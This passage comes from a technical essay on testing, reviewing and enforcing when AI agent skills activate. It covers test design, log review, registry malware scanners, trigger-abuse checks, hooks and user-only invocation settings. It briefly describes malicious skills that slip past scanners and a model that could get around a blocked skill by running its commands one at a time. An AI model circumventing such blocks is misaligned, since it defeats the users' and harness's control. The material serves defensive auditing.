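The most useful exclusions tend to score low on both measures because they cover near-misses, which are close to the skill's subject by definition. The paper nevertheless treats high values as good, on the grounds that an exclusion close to a positive phrase leaves the boundary unclear. Suppose "editing spreadsheet formulas" is 0.3 from the nearest positive phrase in the `csv-analyzer` description, and "weather forecasts" is 0.9 from it. A description that excludes only formulas scores 0.3 on both measures, while one that excludes only weather forecasts scores 0.9 on both, even though no agent would have loaded the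 skill for a weather forecast.

A description with no exclusions scores zero on both measures, which explains why human-written skills average close to zero. SkillAxe's revisions score much higher, but that was nearly certain because the method deliberately adds exclusions. An author can use these scores to identify a description with no exclusions, but not to predict how an agent will respond to it, because they measure only the text. When Kang tested added exclusions with an agent, accuracy fell slightly.

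*SkillAxe* reports one result from a working agent, an Excel assistant. The assistant loaded a skill for 35.8% of requests when it had 22 skills made with the paper's method, and for 20.0% when it had 69 unrevised skills. The libraries differ in size and content as well as wording, so the descriptions may not have caused the difference in loading rates. Nobody labelled which loads were appropriate. The assistant solved 26 of 50 test tasks with either library and 8 with none. At a 20% rate, it would have loaded a skill for only about 10 of the tasks, so loading skills can't easily explain all 18 extra successes.

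### Whether the tests cover the skill

A description can pass every test because the tests leave out most of what it covers. Si, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?*, measured a similar gap at Alibaba Cloud, where skills guide agents through jobs such as setting up servers. They list everything a skill tells the agent to do and then work out which of these steps each test should exercise. If a skill has $n$ steps, and $c_j$ is 1 when at least one test covers step $j$ and 0 otherwise, the skill's test adequacy is

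$$\text{STA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

A skill for deploying a web application may tell the agent to create a private network if none exists. If every test starts with a network in place, the tests never cover that step, and a fault in it can reach customers.

A language model proposes the list of steps in three separate runs, and people review both the list and the model's judgement of which steps each test covers. Alibaba Cloud requires a coverage score of at least 80% before testing whether a skill works. At the first assessment, the median score across 157 skills was 91.3%, but 57 skills (36.3%) scored below 80% and 76 (48.4%) scored below the recommended 90%. Si and colleagues haven't yet measured how often reviewers agree, or whether skills work better after their authors fill the gaps.

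The score applies to the steps in a skill's procedure, not to when an agent loads the skill, but the same method works for a description. The one for `csv-analyzer` lists four kinds of work (statistics, derived columns, charts and cleaning) and three file types (CSV, TSV and Excel), and it also covers requests that never mention CSV or analysis. The three suitable requests in the earlier table cover five of these eight items, or 63%. The remaining suitable requests should therefore include a TSV file, a cleaning job and summary statistics.

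Activation tests also don't show whether loading the skill improves the work. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compared runs with and without a skill and found that the overall result was worse with the skill in 87 of 947 cases. Some of these were failed runs, but in others the agent found the skill and then skipped a check or gave an incomplete answer. Testers can use live runs to distinguish these cases from ones where the agent never opened the skill.

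### After the tests pass

Authors usually write test requests with the skill's description in mind, so the requests tend to share its vocabulary and may not represent real ones. Real requests are a better source, but the author should take them from all sessions, not only those in which the agent loaded the skill. Otherwise the test set will leave out the requests that the description misses. Test sets are also usually split evenly between requests that should load the skill and requests that shouldn't. This split doesn't reflect how common near-misses are in practice, so an author can't infer the real share of wrong loads from the test result.

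**Long conversations.** The guide's script sends one request to a new session, and Lee and colleagues will do the same in a fresh copy of a small project. Neither test shows whether a skill still activates after two hours of work, when the catalogue is far back in the context and the agent has settled into a way of working. A skill author could test this by adding a request to the end of some saved real conversations, though each run would cost more because the model has to process the whole conversation.

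A description that passes when its skill is the only one installed may fail beside a competing skill or when a search step chooses the candidates. Zhou and colleagues tuned tool descriptions for short, fixed lists and then tested them in a search over all 16,000 tools. These descriptions gained 0.4 to 1.0 points over the originals, while descriptions tuned for the search itself gained 3.7 to 4.5 points, though the second group included only tools that the search had wrongly returned. An author should test with the catalogue of skills that users will have, but the author of a public skill can't know what that is.

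**New versions.** *Cutting 160 Claude Code skill descriptions to 130 characters* (rulestack, November 2026) reported that all 160 shortened descriptions fitted into the catalogue of Claude Code 2.1.319, but that version 2.1.322 left one out. The skill with the missing description could have passed a thorough test a few days earlier. Repeating the test after every update to the model or harness would catch such changes. At Lee and colleagues' average cost per run, 60 runs would cost about $5.

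### Who decides the correct label

Each test result depends on somebody's judgment of whether the skill should activate, recorded as a label. If two of 20 labels are wrong, a perfect description scores 18, and one that reproduces the mistakes scores 20. Revising the perfect description to fix its training failures would then make it worse.

One way to set the label is to ask whether the agent needs the skill, but the answer depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models try each of the same 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator. They counted the calculator as necessary for a problem if the model got it wrong at least once. By this measure, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. A single label for each problem would therefore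 often be wrong for at least one of the models.

This definition is strict, since a model that is right 95% of the time will make at least one mistake in ten attempts about 40% of the time. More importantly, it doesn't suit skills that control how the agent works. `csv-analyzer` is unnecessary for adding a profit-margin column under Cheng and colleagues' definition, but the skill's author wants it to load to protect the original file.

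People also disagree about difficult cases. In *RideWay* (2026), a test of how efficiently agents complete tasks, two people compared 23 pairs of runs that differed only in their use of tools and agreed on 78% of them. They agreed on all 17 pairs that differed in the number of turns. In *R^2* (2026), a person and a model judged whether an agent had needed to call an image tool and agreed in 74% of 93 cases. These samples are small and limited to hard cases, but they are relevant to near-misses, which are also hard to judge.

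Some requests have more than one right answer. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks accept only one combination of tools for each request, so they count equally good alternatives as errors. Zhou and colleagues partly avoided this problem by allowing several correct skills per request. They also concluded that no wording can separate two skills whose purposes really overlap, such as one that finds people and one that finds internal information about people. Somebody first has to decide which skill should handle those requests.

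For most skills, the author writes both the description and the labels, so a good result shows that agents do what the author intended, which may not be what users want. For example, the author of `csv-analyzer` labels the budget request "no" because the skill doesn't edit formulas, while a user might want it to load for any Excel file so that the agent never overwrites an original. It would help if a second person labeled the requests without seeing the author's answers. Where the two disagree, the author should settle the case in the description before testing whether agents follow it.

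## What a reviewer can establish about the rule

People other than a skill's author sometimes need to check its activation condition. A company might review a skill before installing it for its staff, or investigate why an agent overwrote a customer's file. The reviewer can ask which requests the description covers, whether it matches what the skill does, and whether the agent followed it. Each question needs different evidence:

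| Question | Evidence | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests does the description cover? | SKILL.md and its earlier versions | Anyone with access to the skill |
| Does it match what the skill does? | The procedure, any scripts, and trial runs | Anyone with access to the skill |
| Did the agent follow it? | The request, the catalogue the model received, and the record of loaded skills | The user, or the organisation that runs the agent |

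Authors and registries usually can't see other people's sessions, so they can rarely tell whether agents follow a description in real use.

### Which requests the description covers

The `csv-analyzer` description tells the agent to use the skill when the user has a CSV, TSV or Excel file and needs to "explore, transform or visualize it". Readers could disagree about whether updating the formulas in `budget.xlsx` counts as transforming an Excel file. The author labelled that request "no", but a reviewer who has only the description could reasonably decide that an agent followed the rule by loading the skill, and that the wording is at fault.

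*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often readers agree on what a skill file declares. Two of the researchers separately read 120 SKILL.md files and marked which security-relevant actions each one declared, such as reading files or contacting a server. They chose exactly the same broad categories for 90.0% of the files and exactly the same detailed categories for 78.3%. This was a pilot, and they resolved their disagreements before labelling more files. Reviewers may agree less often about activation conditions, because whether a user "needs to explore" a file is less concrete than whether a skill contacts a server.

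Two reviewers can test a description by applying it to the same requests before seeing what the agent did. If they disagree about a request, the description doesn't settle that case, so it would be unfair to count either choice by the agent as a violation.

### Whether the description matches the skill

SkillScope, a tool by He et al., checks whether a skill's code stays within the scope that its SKILL.md declares. A program first finds the security-relevant operations in the code, such as running a command or reading a password. It links two operations if data or control can pass between them, for example from a line that reads a password to a line that sends a web request. GPT-5 then compares the resulting map of operations and links with SKILL.md. It flags the skill as inconsistent if the code uses something that SKILL.md neither mentions nor implies, or moves data across a security boundary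 that SKILL.md doesn't cover.

Code nearly always contains more detail than the text about it, so SkillScope has a separate result, *coarser description*, for cases where the extra detail stays within the declared scope. Suppose `csv-analyzer` came with a script for making charts. If the script saved them to `output/chart.png`, the description would only be coarser than the code, because it already mentions charts. If the script sent the user's data to an online charting service that SKILL.md never mentioned, the skill would be inconsistent even without an outright contradiction, because SKILL.md would leave out behaviour beyond the declared scope.

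He and colleagues ran SkillScope on 4,556 public skills that contain code. Two of the researchers also reviewed every skill without seeing its results:

| SkillScope's result | Skills | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 487 | 413 inconsistent, 74 consistent |
| Coarser description | 1,106 | 1,106 coarser |
| Consistent | 2,963 | 15 inconsistent, 2,948 consistent |

About 85% of SkillScope's flags were correct. The reviewers judged 428 skills inconsistent, or 9.4% of the collection, and SkillScope flagged all but 15 of them. In just over half of the 413 confirmed cases, the code sent a credential, such as an API key, to an outside service, and SKILL.md did not cover this. Many of these skills may be harmless, because online services often require a key. He and colleagues did not judge the skill authors' intentions.

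The figure for coarser descriptions, 24.3%, is less certain. The reviewers agreed with SkillScope on all 1,106 of these skills, which is surprising for a judgement the paper calls subjective. They also listed all 74 wrongly flagged skills as consistent, although SkillScope had flagged 35 of them for details within a declared capability, such as a particular file path where SKILL.md mentions reading local files. By the paper's definition, those 35 seem to belong with the coarser descriptions.

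SkillScope also compares the code with the whole of SKILL.md, while an agent deciding whether to load a skill sees only the name and description. If the procedure mentions a credential on line 200, SkillScope counts it as declared, although the agent hasn't read that line when it decides. In this collection, the share of skills whose description omits such behaviour must be at least 9.4%, and is probably much higher. Such an omission isn't always a fault, since a short description can't list everything.

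*SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) examined 7,577 popular skills on skills.sh and found that 72.6% contained only Markdown text. SkillScope can't check text-only skills such as `csv-analyzer`.

Their own method, SkillSpec, covers written instructions as well as code. It summarises each step of a skill in a form that computer scientists use to reason about programs:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

SkillSpec describes a step $C$ by two conditions, $P$ and $Q$. If $P$ is true before $C$ runs, $Q$ should be true afterwards. SkillSpec derives one version of these conditions from the text around the step, with the step itself hidden, and others from what the step does. A difference between the versions suggests a defect. In one audiobook skill, the surrounding text implies that the step joins several audio files into one, but the code also deletes the original files.

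An agent then tries to confirm each suspected defect in an isolated environment, and people review the ones it accepts. Zhang and colleagues confirmed 763 defects in 239 of the 515 skills they examined. The reviewers accepted 67.1% of the reported code defects but only 55.4% of those in written instructions, which are harder to check. The sample combines popular skills with skills from SkillsBench, so its defect rate may not hold for public skills generally.

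Zhang and colleagues treat triggering as part of a skill's correctness, along with execution and the result. When SkillSpec flags a possible defect in written instructions, it checks whether a realistic request could lead an agent to those instructions, given that the frontmatter governs activation. But the paper sorts its 763 confirmed defects into incorrect requirements, missing constraints, conflicts and faulty implementation. There is no category for triggering, so the figures don't show how many activation conditions were faulty.

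SkillSpec also assumes that SKILL.md states what users want. If the description of `csv-analyzer` were "Use for any spreadsheet task", SkillSpec might detect that the procedure can't edit formulas. It would probably treat the procedure as defective, even though narrowing the description would be the simplest fix.

A successful result doesn't prove that a skill is sound, because a capable agent may work around its defects. After human reviewers rejected 197 suspected defects in written instructions, Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify them. It classified 39 (19.8%) as problems that the agent would repair with ordinary common sense. A less capable model might not repair them. Similarly, a correct spreadsheet doesn't show whether the agent activated the right skill.

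Formal analysis can give stronger assurance about what a skill can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a method intended to prove, within a mathematical model, that a skill can't use resources beyond those it declares. A reviewer might use it to show that `csv-analyzer` can only read and write local files. The agent could still wrongly load the skill for the budget request without exceeding those permissions.

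### Reviewing a log

A reviewer needs records of real use to find out whether agents follow a description. Suppose a company's agent loaded `csv-analyzer` for 40 of 500 logged requests. The reviewer reads those 40 requests and decides that the skill suited 31 of them. So 78% of the loads were correct, but this doesn't show how many suitable requests the agent missed.

The reviewer has to judge whether each of the other 460 requests needed the skill. Searching for file names with the rule $F$ is quick but misses requests such as the one for a chart from "this data file". A random sample can also include those requests.

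Suppose the reviewer reads 92 of the 460 requests, chosen at random, and finds six that needed the skill. That suggests about 30 misses in the 460, so the agent loaded the skill for 31 of roughly 61 suitable requests, or 51%. Because the sample is small, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 63, which would put the activation rate between 33% and 74%. Reading all 460 would remove the sampling error but not the disagreements about what the description covers.

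The reviewer also needs the attachments and session history, as well as the text of each request. If a request refers to "this data file", only the attachment shows whether the file is a table or a photograph. In a long session, the agent may learn only later that a task involves a CSV file, so the reviewer should judge each decision by what the agent had seen at the time.

### Why the catalogue matters

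Even a clear miss can have different causes. The agent may have skipped the skill for the profit-margin request in any of these situations:

| Entry in the catalogue | Explanation of the miss |
|---|---|
| The full description | The model received the rule and didn't follow it |
| The name alone | The harness had removed the rule |
| No entry | The harness hadn't offered the skill to the model |

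The remedy depends on which of these happened. Rewriting the description might help in the first case but would do nothing if the harness had left it out.

A reviewer can't reconstruct the catalogue from the current SKILL.md, because someone may have edited the file since the session and the harness may have shortened the description to make room for others. The catalogue can also change during a session, so a copy saved at the start may be out of date.

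The reviewer also needs to know the harness version. According to Anthropic, Claude could run Claude Code's bundled `verify` skill on its own before version 2.1.215, but since then only the user can start it. If the agent never ran the skill during a session, that might be a miss in an earlier version, but not in 2.1.215 or later.

The overflow warnings in Claude Code's debug log and in Codex can help explain a miss, but they don't reproduce the catalogue. The most complete evidence is the full input the model received at each step. An organisation can capture it by routing the harness's requests through a proxy, a program that passes them on to the model and keeps a copy. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, used a proxy in a similar way to count tokens.

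Full inputs contain users' messages and files, so storing them creates a privacy risk. A harness could avoid much of that risk by saving only a timestamped copy of the catalogue whenever an entry changes. A reviewer could usually tell whether the model had the rule from that copy, the request and the list of loaded skills.

### Asking the model why

A reviewer could also ask the agent why it didn't use `csv-analyzer`. It might answer that adding a column was simple enough to do without a skill. That may be true, but the model writes the answer afterwards from the conversation in its context, and has no separate record of what caused its choice. The question also draws the model's attention to a skill it may never have considered.

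Reasoning the model wrote before acting is somewhat better evidence. If it wrote that `csv-analyzer` was available but unnecessary, the reviewer at least knows it had noticed the skill. The reasoning may still omit something that influenced the choice. For example, models sometimes favour tools that appear early in a list, and a model could choose a tool for that reason but cite the tool's features instead.

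A reviewer can test the agent's explanation with an experiment. Suppose the agent loads the skill in 2 of 20 repeated runs, and in 15 of 20 after the reviewer moves the skill's description to the top of the catalogue. The task is equally simple in both sets, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. The reviewer could also keep the order fixed and make the task harder. If the agent then loads the skill much more often, its explanation becomes more credible. Either result is stronger evidence than the agent's answer alone, though it applies only to the model and catalogue tested.

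### What registry scanners examine

Most people who install a skill won't run experiments like these, and may rely on the registry's checks instead. Yang and colleagues list the scanners that five registries run:

| Registry | Scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard |
| SkillMD | Its own review, Cisco's Skill Scanner, SkillSpector |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
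| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

These scanners are mainly meant to find malicious or unsafe skills. Yang and colleagues tested the four whose code and blocking rules they could examine, along with two that no registry uses, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best scanner used by a registry, Cisco's, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 17.8% of the harmless ones.

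Some scanners also compare a skill's declared scope with its behaviour. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had contributed to harmless skills being blocked, and 345 of these concerned such a mismatch. In 43% of the 345, the mismatch was real. For example, the skill might have overstated its functions or requested permissions it didn't need. These findings count as false alarms in a study of malware, but a reviewer checking the description's accuracy would want to see them. In another 39%, the scanner was wrong or had too little evidence.

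Results can also change when someone repeats a scan. Yang and colleagues ran several scanners three times with the same model. On one difficult set of real skills, SkillSpector's verdict changed for 57.4% of them and AI-Infra-Guard's for 64.3%. Changes were less common on the other sets, but a single scan is still weak evidence about an individual skill.

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, which is unrelated to SkillSpec, assesses activation conditions separately from malicious code. It lists three patterns of "trigger abuse": triggers that match common words, triggers that imitate built-in commands or other skills, and generic keywords meant to maximise activation. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends an optional stage for vague triggers, in which a language model reads the skill.

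These findings have little effect on the overall verdict. An overly broad trigger adds 10 points to a skill's risk score, or 13 if the skill contains scripts, and SkillSpector rates any score up to 20 as safe. A skill whose only fault is a trigger that matches almost everything would still be rated safe. This makes sense for a security scanner, but a user could wrongly take the rating to mean that the skill loads at the right time.

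The language model's assessment of a trigger can also be questionable. ClawHub's page for *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, a skill that runs Cisco's scanner, shows a medium-severity SkillSpector finding of "Vague Triggers". Its examples are "check skill safety", "audit skill code" and "security audit skill". Those phrases describe the skill's purpose fairly well, and the Agent Skills guide encourages authors to list situations like these. SkillSpector doesn't run the skill, so the finding doesn't show that any agent loaded it wrongly.

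Cisco's *Skill Scanner* has optional checks for how specific a trigger is and whether skills overlap. The overlap check could help a user who installs several spreadsheet skills, but not a registry that scans each skill separately. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of trigger checks in either scanner. Reviewers may also miss wording written to capture requests, so a scan that finds no broad triggers doesn't rule out manipulation.

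### Requiring evidence of activation

NVIDIA requires more than a scan before it publishes skills for its own products. Its *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* requires skill authors to supply test requests, including some for which the agent should not use the skill. Agents attempt the requests with and without the skill. The resulting report includes a score for "discoverability", which covers whether the skill loads when relevant and stays unloaded otherwise. A low score can block publication.

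In August 2026, NVIDIA reported results for more than 300 skills in Claude Code and Codex. The average discoverability score was 82 out of 100 with the skill installed and 42 without it. An agent without the skill still earns credit for not loading it on unrelated requests and for using its other tools productively. The 40-point rise is therefore not a rise in the activation rate, and a score of 82 doesn't mean that agents loaded the right skill 82% of the time.

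The rule requires fairly little evidence. For 85% of the skills, agents attempted each request only once, so the results can't show how much activation varies between runs. A skill also needs to pass with just one of the supported agents. One that loads reliably in Codex but seldom in Claude Code could therefore be published, although the report would show both scores.

The test result also depends on the choice of requests. According to NVIDIA's *Tier 3*, the tool can generate a set of four requests, three that need the skill and one that doesn't, and the pass mark is 0.7. If the score were the share of correct decisions about loading the skill, an agent that loaded it for every request would get 0.75 and pass. The actual score also depends on how the agent uses the skill, so it might differ. A language model grades the runs, and the tool deletes their working files by default after collecting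 the results. An outside reviewer who wants to check the grading can ask the author to keep those files.

NVIDIA's *Eval Datasets* describes a setting that controls whether the agent can see other skills during the test. A reviewer needs to know how the author set it, since competing skills can change the result. OpenClaw is trying out these tests on ClawHub for skills from official organisations, so some users can now see the results before installing a skill.

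This is one company's condition for publishing its own skills, and it doesn't bind other authors. Legal duties can concern a different risk. Bhardwaj describes Article 17 of the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to manage supply chain risk. To do that, a provider might scan a skill for malware and verify its signature without testing when an agent loads it.

A buyer who needs evidence of correct activation could ask for it in a contract. The supplier would provide the labelled test requests, the number of runs, and separate counts of misses and misfires for each model and harness. It would also save the catalogue from each run so the buyer could tell whether the model received the description.

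## Conditions that software can check instead

Testing and review can show how often an agent follows a description, but they don't make it do so. Some harnesses therefore also support deterministic triggers, which are activation conditions that ordinary software evaluates to yes or no, like the file-name rule $F$. In practice, software often takes over only part of the decision:

| Method | What software decides | What the model still decides |
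|---|---|---|
| Forced check | When the agent must consider every skill | Whether each skill applies, and whether to load it |
| File pattern | Whether the agent is working with a certain kind of file | Whether the skill fits the request |
| Hook | Whether an event has occurred, and what to run | Whether to follow any text the hook adds |
| Explicit invocation | Whether the user typed the skill's name | How to carry out the procedure |

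### Forcing a yes or no on every skill

A hook is an action, usually a command, that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in a session. Claude Code can run one whenever the user sends a message and add its output to the model's context. In *How to Make Claude Code Skills Activate Reliably*, Spence used such a hook to make the agent consider every skill before starting work.

The hook inserts an instruction with three steps. The agent must first write YES or NO and a reason for each skill, then load every skill it marked YES, and only then begin the task. For the profit-margin request, its answer might start like this:

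```
csv-analyzer: YES - the user wants a new column in an Excel file
pdf-forms: NO - the task involves no PDF
```

Spence compared this forced check with two alternatives. One was a single-line instruction to load any skill whose keywords match the request. In the other, a separate model read the request first and told the agent which skills to load. He ran five web development requests ten times each on Claude Haiku 4.5:

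| Request | Simple instruction | Separate model | Forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a page with a form | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Load product data | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Handle a form on the server | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| Write remote functions | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Build a counter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall, as published | 20% | 80% | 84% |

Spence's main comparison is 84% against 20% for the simple instruction. But the five figures for that instruction average 40%, so either one of them or the total is wrong, and the real gap may be 44 points instead of 64. The test also called the model directly and simulated Claude Code instead of running it.

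A second article, Spence's *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, reports a test in Claude Code itself, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 requests. Spence ran it twice and counted how often the agent loaded the right skill:

| Setup | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No hook | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Simple instruction | 13 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Claude Code's own prompt hook | 12 of 22 | 9 of 22 |
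| Separate model | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Forced check | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

Spence suspects that the prompt hook failed because the model gives the hook's text less weight. Anthropic's documentation suggests a simpler explanation. A prompt hook sends its text to a separate model, which returns a decision, so the instruction may never have reached the agent.

The perfect scores probably overstate what a user would see. Spence allowed the agent only the tool that loads skills, so it couldn't skip a skill and start the job with other tools. The forced check's text also includes a worked example that marks two of the four test skills YES. One developer ran both tests with the same four skills, on models that Anthropic has since replaced. The rise from 84% to 100% came with a new model and a new test, so it doesn't show that either change was responsible.

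Spence also tried 24 harder requests, five of which needed no skill. The forced check got 18 right, including all five of those. The separate model got 16 right but wrongly recommended a skill for four of the five. It did slightly better on the 19 requests that needed a skill, getting 15 right against the forced check's 13. The forced check's five correct refusals support only a restraint rate above 55%, by the same calculation that testers use for a run of successful loads.

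The forced check guarantees that the instruction reaches the model with every message. The model can still answer wrongly, or answer YES and then not use the skill. But the check makes some misses visible, because a reviewer can read "csv-analyzer: NO" and the reason beside it.

The check happens when the user sends a message, so it doesn't help an agent that discovers halfway through a task that it has to parse PDFs. The forced check also slowed the agent, which took 10.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 without a hook. With 30 skills, the agent would write 30 lines even in reply to a short follow-up question.

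### Patterns on files and actions

In Claude Code, a skill's frontmatter can include a field called `paths`, which limits automatic loading to work on matching files. For the CSV skill, it might look like this:

```
paths:
  - "**/*.csv"
  - "**/*.tsv"
  - "**/*.xlsx"
```

The patterns cover these file types in the agent's working folder and all its subfolders. Unlike $F$, which tests the text of the request, `paths` tests the files that the agent reads, edits or writes. This corrects both of $F$'s misses in the earlier table. If a user asks for a chart from "this data file" without naming it, the agent still has to open `sales.csv` to make the chart, and the pattern then matches.

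The same change causes new false matches. When the request is to update the formulas in an Excel budget, the pattern matches once the agent opens `budget.xlsx`. It also matches if the agent opens a CSV file to see its columns before writing a script that copies the file into a database.

Anthropic describes `paths` as a limit, so a match allows the agent to load the skill but doesn't require it. The agent won't load the skill by itself while it works only on files that don't match, such as Python files. The patterns can't specify what the user wants done with a file or cover a table that the user pastes into the chat. They also don't match files outside the agent's current folder, such as files in a second copy of the project.

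The field also isn't part of the Agent Skills format, and Anthropic's claude.ai returns an error when someone uploads a skill that contains it. An author could put the patterns in the format's free-form metadata, but Claude Code wouldn't act on them there.

A pattern can also test the agent's own actions. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RESKILL*, present a way of training agents that writes and revises skills during the training. Each skill $k$ has a trigger that software evaluates at every step $t$, using the agent's previous action $a_{t-1}$:

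$$\text{trig}_k(t, a_{t-1}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the skill is general} \\ \mathbf{1}[t = 0] & \text{if it is for the beginning} \\ \mathbf{1}[\text{regex}(\text{pattern}_k, a_{t-1})] & \text{if it has an action pattern} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A general skill loads at every step, and a beginning skill loads only at the first. The third kind loads when the previous action matches a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. In the paper's example, `search\[.*\]` loads advice on reading search results after the agent searches. A CSV skill could use `open\[.*\.csv\]` to load after the agent opens a CSV file.

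These triggers never examine the request, so they don't have to recognise what the user wants. They suit the settings in which He and colleagues tested them, a household simulation with about 14 kinds of action and a question-answering task with two. A coding agent, by contrast, can write any shell command and has dozens of ways to open a table.

ReSkill checks each proposed action pattern against records of earlier attempts and, by default, rejects it if it would have matched in fewer than half. This check removes patterns that never match, but it favours broad ones and would reject a skill for a rare job, such as restoring a database from backup. It also doesn't test whether a pattern matches at the right moments. With the smaller of two models, ReSkill completed 89.8% of the household tasks, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method. That gain comes from the whole training method,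 so it isn't evidence for the patterns alone.

### Hooks that run on an event

The forced check uses a hook to ask the model a question, but a hook can also apply a condition itself. Claude Code gives the hook's script a description of the event, including the user's message. The following script, run whenever the user sends a message, turns $F$ into a working rule:

```
#!/bin/bash
if jq -r '.prompt' | grep -Eiq '\.(csv|tsv|xlsx)'; then
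  cat .claude/skills/csv-analyzer/SKILL.md
fi
```

The second line extracts the message and searches it for one of the three file endings. If it finds one, the third line prints the whole procedure into the model's context. This is almost exactly the database rule for the CSV skill. The procedure reaches the model every time $F$ is 1, regardless of how the description is worded or how many other skills the user has installed.

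The script guarantees only that the skill is loaded, and agents often skip steps of a skill they have loaded. The script also reproduces every mistake that $F$ makes, and it prints the procedure again for each message that names a spreadsheet.

For a rule that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends putting the rule itself in a hook. In the CSV skill, that rule is to leave the original file unchanged. This setting runs a script before the agent edits a CSV file, and the script can refuse the edit:

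```
"PreToolUse": [{
  "matcher": "Edit",
  "hooks": [{
    "type": "command",
    "if": "Edit(*.csv)",
    "command": ".claude/hooks/protect-original.sh"
  }]
}]
```

The `PreToolUse` event occurs just before a tool call. `matcher` selects the tool, and `if` holds a condition written in the small rule language that Claude Code also uses for permissions. A rule names a tool and gives a pattern for its input, so `Bash(rm *)` matches `rm` commands, which delete files. `Edit(src/**)` covers the `src` folder in the agent's working folder, while `Edit(**/src/**)` covers any `src` folder at any depth.

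The language has no "and" or "or" operator. Each `if` holds one rule, so an author who wants either of two conditions to start a script has to define the script twice. If both conditions must be true, the script itself has to check one of them.

This rule misses changes made by scripts, because a call such as `python3 add_column.py` isn't an edit. Agents often change spreadsheets this way, either by following the CSV skill's procedure or out of habit. A hook on shell commands would receive the command, but the command doesn't show what the script will overwrite. A hook that copies the spreadsheets to a backup folder whenever the user sends a message would be safer. It preserves the files as they were at that point, whichever tool the agent uses and whether or not the agent loads the skill.

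A skill's own frontmatter can also define hooks, but Claude Code registers them only when the skill is invoked. A safeguard placed there therefore does nothing if the agent fails to load the skill.

Hooks can fail silently too. Anthropic gives the example of the pattern `mcp__memory`, which seems to cover every tool from a server called `memory` but matches none of them. The correct one is `mcp__memory__.*`. The error affects every call, so a single test reveals it, whereas a description that fails in one run out of ten can pass several tests.

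The filter for shell commands isn't exact. If Claude Code can't determine which commands a line will run, it runs the hook anyway, which is the safer error for a hook that checks for dangerous commands. Anthropic calls the filter "best-effort" and advises using permission rules for anything that must always be blocked or allowed. Permission rules can also apply to skills. For example, denying `Skill(deploy *)` stops the model from running the deployment skill, but no permission rule can make the model load a skill.

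### Leaving the decision to the user

A user can load a skill without relying on the model's judgement by beginning a message with the skill's name, such as `/csv-analyzer`. A skill's author can make this the only way to start it by setting `disable-model-invocation: true`. If the model tries to load the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and instructs the model not to reproduce the steps another way. Software enforces the block but not the instruction, so a model that didn't follow it could still run a deployment skill's commands one at a time, unless permission rules stopped them.

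A skill runs at once if its name starts the message, as in "/deploy staging". If the name comes later, as in "go ahead and /deploy to staging", it only permits the model to run the skill, and the model judges from the wording whether the user asked to run it. A user who writes "Check the tests before I /deploy" has therefore permitted a deployment without requesting one. Anthropic advises leaving off the slash when only mentioning a skill.

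Anthropic moved some of its own skills to this arrangement in Claude Code version 2.1.215, on 19 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026). Claude could previously start `/verify`, which runs an application to confirm a change, and `/code-review` whenever they seemed relevant. After the update, both ran only when the user invoked them. Anthropic said this left users in control of when these longer checks "spend time and tokens". A notice from Anthropic (2026) says the change also applied to `/deep-research`.

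Even Anthropic, which trains the model and writes the descriptions, chose not to rely on the model's judgement about when to start some expensive skills. It gave cost as the reason and published no data on how often the model started them wrongly, so the change doesn't show that this happened often.

Even after the change, the user does not fully control when the agent verifies its work. When `/verify` has to work out how to run a project, it may save the steps as a project skill, also called `verify`. Claude Code instructs the model to run a project skill of that name before most commits. A user who typed `/verify` once may therefore see the agent verify its work unasked in later sessions.

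Codex has an equivalent switch in a separate file, `agents/openai.yaml`:

```
policy:
  allow_implicit_invocation: false
```

The setting defaults to true. According to OpenAI, when it is false, Codex no longer loads the skill based on the content of a request, but a user can still load it by typing `$csv-analyzer`. Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Skills Ecosystem*, recommends false for sensitive or expensive skills. An author who wants a skill to be user-only in both products has to set this twice, because each product keeps the setting in a different place.

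The @skills protocol reverses the default, so that no skill may load unasked unless the project lists it in a file called `.autotrigger`:

```
# skills that may load without a request by name
csv-analyzer
team-flows/
```

This file determines which skills the model may choose from, but the model still uses their descriptions to decide when to load them. A reviewer can see most changes as single added or deleted lines, and a management screen shows the exact text the model will receive. But the file doesn't record every change. The entry `team-flows/` covers everything in that folder, so a colleague who adds a skill there makes it eligible without editing the file. An entry can also point to a provider's online copy of a skill, and the provider can later rewrite the skill's description.

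Explicit invocation can't cover a need the user doesn't recognise. Someone who asks for a profit-margin column may not know that the company has a skill for protecting original files. Yin and colleagues point out that users also forget skills they installed themselves, because they expected the skills to load automatically.

### The case for prose

What a user wants often leaves no trace that software can test. Compare these two requests:

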